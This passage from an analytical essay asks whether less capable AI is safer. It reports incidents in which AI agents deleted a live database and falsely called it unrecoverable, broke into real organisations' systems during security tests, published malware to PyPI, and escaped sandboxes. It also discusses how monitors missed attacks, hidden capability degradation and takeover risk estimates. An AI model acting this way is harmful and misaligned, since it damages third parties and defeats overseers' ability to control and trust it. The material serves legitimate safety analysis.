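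## Agents that act on their own mistakes

The argument's fifth premise is that people and AI agents adjust when a system becomes less reliable. An agent that works for hours without supervision has to detect its own mistakes before it acts on them. The damage from those mistakes depends on what the agent is capable of, what it has permission to access or change, and whether it detects when it is wrong.

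A formula for accidents separates these factors:

A = n × m × (1 − c) × D

A is the expected damage in a year and n is the number of tasks. The agent makes a dangerous mistake in a share m of the tasks and catches a share c of those mistakes in time. D is the average damage from a mistake it misses. A more capable agent usually has a lower m. Permissions limit D, because an agent that can only read a database can't delete it.

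A weaker agent can be safer than a stronger one, but only if its owner takes the weakness into account. In the earlier example of accidents, the weak agent had an error rate of 10 percent and the strong one 2 percent. If each catches half of its mistakes and a missed mistake costs $1,000, then over 1,000 tasks a year the weak agent does $50,000 of damage and the strong one $10,000. If the owner restricts the weak agent so that a missed mistake costs only $100, its damage falls to $5,000.

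### Wide permissions and simple commands

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he then did.

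Deleting a database takes very little skill, so a much weaker agent could have done the same. This agent could do it because it had permission to change live data. It also wrongly said the damage was permanent, and a more trusting user might have given up on recovering the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which lowers D without making the agent less capable.

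### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Claude models got into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, the flag. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off its hacking filters, as it does in other tests of ability.

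Anthropic described three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching the records of 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, it published a much longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as severe.

The earliest incident, in January, began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistakenly gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other ways to continue. It found the open internet connection and reached a machine belonging to an organisation that had no part in the test. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator access. It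 collected more passwords, changed settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability in training, but the model still broke into a real company's website during an exercise. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company's website. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real and that the 433 people in the database were real users. It downloaded all their email addresses, read private data, copied chat histories and probably deleted one person's account. Four separate runs of the exercise led to the same company, and no run ended when the model recognised that the system was real.

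Mythos 5 went to much greater lengths. It found instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and first tried to get a phone number so it could sign up for one. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

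PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its passwords to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not acceptable. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

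An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target, reached the internet, and ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy, then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and got into one outside system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. It stopped after recognising a real company's name and declaring the company out of bounds.

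The three models in the July account used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and opening pages that required no login, and didn't exploit any complex flaws. Making them worse at writing exploits, the skill that separates Opus 5 most clearly from Mythos 5, would therefore have done little to protect these organisations.

### How Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. It noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. This was consistent with more advanced models responding better, though Anthropic wanted more testing before relying on that.

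The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could do harm.

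The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers took each result the model had seen during the incident and showed it, by itself, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but rarely did so during the task.

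The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. In 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, the model acknowledged that its target might be real. But it still went ahead in about 45 percent of them, the same as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the researchers added a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

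Opus 4.7 responded to information about whether it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, which is unsurprising because the model had already written that it was. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company 69 percent of the time. When the researchers added a notice on the company's system forbidding access, this fell to 23 percent, and nearly all of those actions only read information. A direct instruction not to touch the system stopped the actions completely. Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission and almost never checked.

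The replays also make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When the researchers restarted it from the moment it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 percent chance within 500. If its decisions depend on one another, as they may well do, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

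METR is also investigating the incidents. Its initial agreement lasts eight weeks and gives it access to employees who may share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR's 5 November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

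Similar behaviour has turned up outside Anthropic's own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in July in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub and tried to deceive software maintainers there. The institute attributed all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about Mythos 5.

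### Capability and recklessness

A handful of incidents can't establish which models are most dangerous, so Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran eight models through them. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Another simulation gave the models ordinary programming work they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their *sandbox*, the isolated environment they ran in.

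| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column rises or falls consistently with capability. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the set, yet it did something severely harmful less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had judged much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, behaved best in the hacking exercise. But Sonnet 4.6, which is older and weaker than Sonnet 5, tried to leave the sandbox more often than any other model.

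The differences between models are more informative than the percentages. An AI system played the other parts in these simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The models also did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic still finds the behaviour worrying, because a model that attacks whatever it believes is a simulation will do real damage when it is mistaken.

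Later models continue the pattern. Help Net Security reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 percent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent. Mythos 5.2, the strongest of the five models, had the lowest rate, at 3.1 percent. However, it also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test, so it may behave differently when it has no such suspicion.

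Differences in training seem to explain much of this. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version partly on exercises that were impossible to complete, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these exercises. The two scored about the same on Anthropic's alignment tests at the time, and employees found the second much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

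A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises of this kind. The copy's reasoning scored about 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both started from the same partly trained model, so the difference comes from their later training.

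Training can also make an agent more willing to do harm. In a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did in 38 percent of runs. Researchers had deliberately trained this variant to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in its tests. The simulation measured willingness rather than skill, so the steps were easy enough for all the models.

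### Confidence in a wrong conclusion

A well-calibrated agent would slow down or ask for help when unsure, and so catch more of its mistakes. The models in these incidents mostly became more confident as they went on.

Anthropic's researchers stopped the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. Although the evidence that the internet was real grew, the figure fell to about 15 percent by the model's 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th.

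In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most. In 56 percent of similar exchanges, the model withdrew its earlier doubt and asserted that nothing was real. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

Even a true 5 percent would have been a good reason to stop, because this run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and small probabilities of serious harm add up quickly over that many.

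Opus 4.7 was overconfident that it had permission. In one replay it put the probability that it was authorised at 95 percent. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded that it did not and that it should have stopped. It conceded this every time the researchers asked both questions. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias whenever they pointed it out.

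These models could often recognise the mistake once a person asked the right question. Making them less capable would not have led them to ask it themselves, and might have left them less able to answer. On Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6 out of 10, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, a less capable predecessor that averaged about 2.4.

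Stronger models can still misjudge their own work. In an assessment that thezvi quotes, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing biological literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated" about how original its ideas were and which technical details mattered. An agent with this fault could spend days on a worthless project and then wrongly report a discovery.

### Why stronger agents may still be more dangerous

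Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the opposite of what the simulations suggest. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, worries mainly about *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and works against them. The first reason is that a model that can do more complex reasoning without writing it down is more likely to become egregiously misaligned without anyone noticing.

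Redwood's second reason is that people use an AI more and give it wider permissions when it is more capable. Today they rarely let an AI act alone where a mistake would do a lot of damage. As AIs improve, running them without supervision will become so productive that many people will do it. In the formula, n and D both rise with capability.

Anthropic already shows some sign of this. In METR's informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. People overestimate such gains, but employees who think a model makes them much more productive will probably give it more work.

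The third reason is that gaining power is difficult. An AI would have to sabotage research or security undetected, or escape its developer's control, and then outcompete humans. A weak model would fail at one of these steps even if its developer were careless. This is the same as the earlier argument about long tasks, and it is strong for catastrophes of this kind.

Redwood roughly estimates the risk if a company takes no special measures against hidden misalignment. For AIs that triple the speed of AI research, the risk is as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5 percent for AIs that increase the speed tenfold, and 25 percent for AIs just able to automate the research completely. Redwood acknowledges that these are guesses, but a hundredfold increase in risk would outweigh any plausible benefit from fewer ordinary accidents.

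The incidents in the security tests are consistent with this view. The models worked on their assigned tasks, never tried to hide what they were doing, and didn't cooperate with other agents. They were reckless, but not egregiously misaligned in Redwood's sense. A model could become steadily less reckless while the chance of hidden, deliberate misalignment rises.

In its documents on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly considered the model its best aligned so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled and careful mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more remote and dangerous places. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model also examines abilities that would make misbehaviour harder to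 catch, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that nobody can read.

The same thing can happen with the two agents from the start of this section as with the two guides. The strong agent missed a fifth as many mistakes as the weak one and did $10,000 of damage a year when each missed mistake cost $1,000. If its owner then trusts it with systems where a missed mistake costs $10,000, it does $100,000 of damage a year, twice as much as the weak agent did. The wider permissions more than cancel the benefit of its greater care. The owner controls those permissions, though, unlike the dangers of a mountain.

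There is also some doubt about whether strong models will fail by pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which changes from run to run. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model can improve and become more incoherent at the same time, where incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and variance from 0.1 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but incoherence rises from 25 to 50 percent. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. The effect of size depended on the task, though larger models were more incoherent in several experiments. The researchers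 expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

If they are right, agents' accidents will matter more relative to deliberate sabotage than Redwood's argument implies. The Claude incidents only partly fit this. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and the research model reached the same wrong conclusion about the internet in 75 percent of replays. Those mistakes were systematic, so running the agent several times and comparing the results would not have exposed them.

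### Failures that people can see

Another argument for weaker agents is that they fail early and visibly, while the damage is small, so people learn what to fix. Replit separated its databases after a customer lost data. Anthropic calls the break-ins "valuable warning shots". It added simulations of them to its standard tests and introduced monitors that can halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

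But people can learn from a failure only if they notice it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, and it began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own.

Anthropic checked whether its automatic monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor, built on Opus 4.8, reads records of what agents have done. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions. It also caught the research model, but probably only because that model had identified the harm in writing.

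A different monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that model's actions looked like part of an ordinary exercise. Across both monitors, the weakest of the three models was the easiest to catch. This supports the idea that weaker agents fail more visibly, but the evidence comes from very few runs.

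Weaker models can also serve as monitors. Redwood describes tests to identify models that are too limited to be egregiously misaligned, so that developers can trust them to help control stronger ones. The case of Mythos 5 points to a weakness in this plan, because even a fully trustworthy monitor can accept a stronger model's bad argument.

Some of the most effective measures in Anthropic's experiments had nothing to do with capability. Properly closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. When the research model had a working way to abandon an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where its target had disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task.

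Instructions were less dependable. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in bounds, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An owner who wants an agent to leave a live database alone should remove its access to the database, because the agent may stop following an instruction long before it finishes the job.

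## How people use a tool that is often wrong

A person who reads an AI system's answer before acting on it can catch mistakes, so a less accurate tool does no extra damage if its users check it more carefully. The argument's fifth premise assumes that they will. People tend to trust a tool less when they know it is worse, but often they don't know, and they miss some mistakes even when they check.

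### How many errors get through

If a check always finds the error, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of outputs that nobody checks. In an invented example, people check 90 percent of outputs when the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, 40 percent when it is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 10 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. The table shows how many errors get through if checks find every error, and if they miss one in five.

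| Error rate | Outputs checked | Uncaught errors, perfect checks | Uncaught errors, checks miss one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If people catch every error in the outputs they check, a moderately accurate tool does the most harm, because it is good enough for people to relax but still makes a fair number of mistakes. Raising the tool's error rate from 5 to 20 percent would cut uncaught errors by a third, but only if users noticed and increased their checking from 40 to 90 percent of outputs. If they kept checking 40 percent, uncaught errors would rise fourfold, from 3 to 12 percent of outputs. They would have to check 85 percent just to keep uncaught errors at 3 percent.

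If checks miss one error in five, the least accurate tool does the most harm, even though people watch it closely. In this example, the middle tool is the worst of the three only if a check finds at least 94 percent of errors, which is a high standard for someone reading a fluent answer on a subject they don't know well. The most accurate tool is the safest in both columns. Weakening therefore helps only with a tool of middling quality, and only if its users notice the change and can recognise a mistake.

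### Operators who stop paying attention

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, a computer may run the process while a person watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job. The more reliable the computer is, the less there is for them to see, and experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for only about half an hour.

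Operators who rarely control the plant also lose the skill to do so. Those who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation, and the process is probably behaving strangely, since that is usually why a person is needed. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

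Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operators attentive and in practice, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work.

Bainbridge thought that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. People tend to get worse gradually as conditions get harder, and some engineers counted this as a human strength, but Bainbridge didn't want computers to imitate it.

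Three decades later, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and understood less of what was going on. These problems seemed most likely once the machine chose what to do instead of only analysing information.

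Degree of automation corresponds to a model's autonomy rather than its reliability, so these experiments don't show what happens when a tool makes more mistakes. They do suggest that people may stay more alert when a model presents evidence and leaves the decision to them than when it recommends an action. It is uncertain how far this applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable.

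### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the effect of accuracy directly. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1. An AI system gives a signal about the candidate, and the recruiter can either act on it or find out the truth, which takes time and effort worth C. The recruiter investigates only if the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, they investigate when they are less than 90 percent sure either way.

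A useless AI system gives the recruiter no information, so they investigate every candidate and make no mistakes. With a perfect system, they make no mistakes and put in no effort. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes follows a wrong signal, so accuracy is lower. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's assumption, made to keep the mathematics simple, that investigating always reveals the truth.

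In the model, someone who underestimates the tool's accuracy investigates more and never makes worse decisions as a result. By the same reasoning, someone who overestimates it, such as a user who doesn't know their tool has become worse, investigates too little.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The others had a system that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or over 99 percent of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs was. They practised with it on eight applications and received feedback before reviewing the 32 that counted.

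| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

These figures are estimates that adjust for differences between the recruiters. They support part of the fifth premise, because people who knew that their tool was worse followed it less and spent about 50% longer on each application. The extra care made up for the tool's lower accuracy, but there is little sign that it did more, since the difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence. The group with the weaker AI scored higher, at about 7.4 compared with 7.2, but the result was on the border of statistical significance.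 More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI.

The averages, taken at face value, show where the mistakes came from. In 100 applications, the 85 percent system gave 15 wrong recommendations. The recruiters accepted about 7 of them and rejected about 18 correct ones. The 75 percent system gave 25 wrong recommendations. The recruiters accepted only about one of them but rejected about 23 correct ones. The totals are nearly the same, at about 26 and 25 mistakes. Catching 24 errors in 25 seems too good for people who got more than a quarter of decisions wrong without help, so the exact split is doubtful. But it shows that a person who overrides a tool more often also rejects more good advice.

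Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues instead that the employer should remove the people from a simple prediction task like this one, because the 85 percent system would have done much better alone than the recruiters did with it. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, one system was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", and either the words or the number could have changed the recruiters' behaviour. He suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

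The experiment therefore shows that professionals can compensate for a moderately worse tool if their employer tells them it is worse and they take more time. It doesn't show that a worse tool is safer, since the group with the nearly perfect system still did best by far.

### Trusting a language model on the wrong task

Unlike the recruiters' tool, which did one job at a known accuracy, a language model does thousands of jobs, some much better than others, so it is hard to know when to check its work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 study of consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, those with access worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a business problem that the model tended to get wrong, and on that problem consultants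 who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer than those without it. Users who had received brief training in how to use the model did no better than those who had not.

On the chosen problem, the consultants would have done better without AI, even though they were skilled and the model helped them on other tasks. A much weaker model might have done less damage because they would have trusted it less in general, and a model strong enough to solve the problem would have done none.

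Experience with a tool that is often wrong reduces users' trust in it, at least when they eventually discover its mistakes, as the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial did. Users who never find out whether an answer was right have no such experience to learn from.

### Partly automated and driverless cars

Driving is hard to reconcile with the view that weaker automation is safer. A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from other vehicles, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. Bainbridge thought people couldn't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Dell'Acqua mentions a US government investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, some of them fatal.

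*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of simulator and road studies, compared cars that control only their speed with cars that also steer. Drivers completed 12 percent more tasks on an in-car screen than manual drivers did when the car controlled only its speed, and 161 percent more when it also steered. In both kinds of car, drivers who were busy with other things were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers. Drivers asked to look out for objects could be more aware than manual drivers, so automation doesn't have to make people inattentive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

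Inattention matters only if it leads to crashes. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Waymo's taxis, which have no driver, look much safer. Also in 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries.

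The two results don't fairly compare more automation with less. Waymo took part in the study of its own cars, and the 92 percent figure rested on only two injury claims, where the researchers expected about 26 from human drivers. Its taxis ran in a few cities that the company had chosen and mapped. They carry more sensors than an ordinary car, and professionals maintain them. Owners of partly automated cars drive them anywhere, often on motorways, and insurance claims don't show whether the system was on when the car crashed.

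Even at face value, the figures show only that a weaker version of automation brings little benefit and a stronger one brings a lot, not that partial automation is worse than none. The weaker version also depends on having a person in the driver's seat, so there would be no reason to expect fewer crashes if Waymo made its software less capable and left the seat empty.

### Answers made worse on purpose

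Users may not know that a tool has been weakened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had arranged for the model to give less effective help with some work on building advanced AI, such as work on the computer systems for training large models, without telling the affected users. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a passage in the model's documentation, which stated that these measures would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) quotes three possible methods: changing the instructions the model receives, steering its internal activity as it writes, and retraining a small number of its parameters. thezvi records that the documentation also promised that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests".

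Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations produced 1 percent of all traffic, about 3 percent of their requests would get a worse answer. An engineer who couldn't tell which 3 percent would have to check everything more carefully or risk relying on a worse answer.

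The reaction to Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 was hostile, including from people who usually agree with the company about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that some researchers also thought the limits would make a model harder to evaluate or trust.

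Anthropic apologised and changed course within a day or so. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and so affect fewer harmless requests, but Anthropic now thought choosing a hidden one had been the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did.

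A developer that doesn't want to give its model's best answer has three options, which differ mainly in what the user knows.

| | What an honest user knows | How they can respond | What a malicious user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model won't answer | Look elsewhere | The filter caught the request |
| Announced fallback | A weaker model wrote the answer | Check it more carefully or look elsewhere | The filter caught the request |
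| Hidden degradation | Nothing | They have no reason to change anything | Little, unless they test the answer |

When a model refuses some tasks, users can see which ones it won't do and adjust. Hidden degradation makes the model less reliable while everything still looks normal. This is the case in the first calculation where a tool gets worse and people keep checking it as before. It also breaks Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

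The last column is the best argument for hiding the change because, as with advice on weapons, a wrong answer may delay a malicious user for longer than a refusal. The argument is persuasive if nearly everyone affected is malicious and a wrong answer can't hurt anybody else. But filters are much better at detecting topics than intentions. In the first days after Fable 5's release, users complained about blocks on mathematics, biology and chemistry, and one posted a screenshot of the model refusing to explain mitochondria. A refusal like that is irritating, but the user knows to open a textbook, whereas a subtly wrong explanation could have ended up in somebody's work.

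People may not see the notice that a fallback model has answered. Anthropic's own apps show users a notice. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 is normally told that a request was blocked and why, and can choose to have another model answer instead. If it does, the response records the switch, but users are told only if the company's software passes this on. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test of long tasks in which, according to the evaluators, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. Opus 4.8 took over partway through, and the switch was recorded only in a separate log, not in the response.

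Fallbacks to a weaker model happen in ordinary work too. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and other command-line tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. An agent that works for hours may therefore deliver a result produced by two models of different ability. The user needs to know which parts the weaker model produced in order to check those first.

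### Strong averages and weak spots

Even when no one has deliberately changed a model, its general quality is a poor guide to which of its answers need checking. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants.

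These models could solve at least one version of every problem, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because the tasks were too hard. Even if each answer has an independent 97 percent chance of being right, someone who asks 20 questions has only a 54 percent chance of getting all 20 right. However, the test exaggerates everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong.

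Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Models are particularly bad at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, they counted correctly between 4.6 and 27.5 percent of the time, even though newer models did better overall. The strongest models were not the best at everything. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at recognising colours. A person who knows about such gaps can check the counts in a picture and worry less about the rest, but few people would expect a model with expert-level mathematics to miscount objects.

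Asking a model how accurate it is doesn't help much. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models two examples of a kind of visual question and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions they would get right. The models predicted about 84 percent on average, whether they had answered both examples correctly, one or neither. Agents can be just as overconfident about their own work. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it stated calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had a source for them, had estimated them or had made them up. The only way to tell was to redo the calculation.

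The checking rates at the start are therefore optimistic for language models, because they assume people know a tool's error rate for the task at hand. Someone who decides how much to check based on a model's average performance will check too much where the model is strong and too little where it is weak.

### Advice that sounds reasonable

Plausible errors are especially dangerous when a user can't easily test them. A 2025 case report by Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and consulted ChatGPT. For three months he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. He had bromide poisoning, which is now rare but was common a century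 ago, when many sedatives contained bromide.

Bromide can sensibly replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, but not in food. The suggestion therefore had some basis, and sodium bromide looks and tastes much like salt. Bromide builds up in the body slowly, so nothing went visibly wrong at first, and by the time he could have learned from the mistake, he was too ill to recognise it.

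The model was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both far weaker than the models of 2026. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. A better model would probably have asked what the substitute was for, and a much worse one might have produced nonsense that nobody would act on. We can't tell from one case how often a middling model causes such harm. The doctors also never saw the man's conversation, so he may have ignored a warning.
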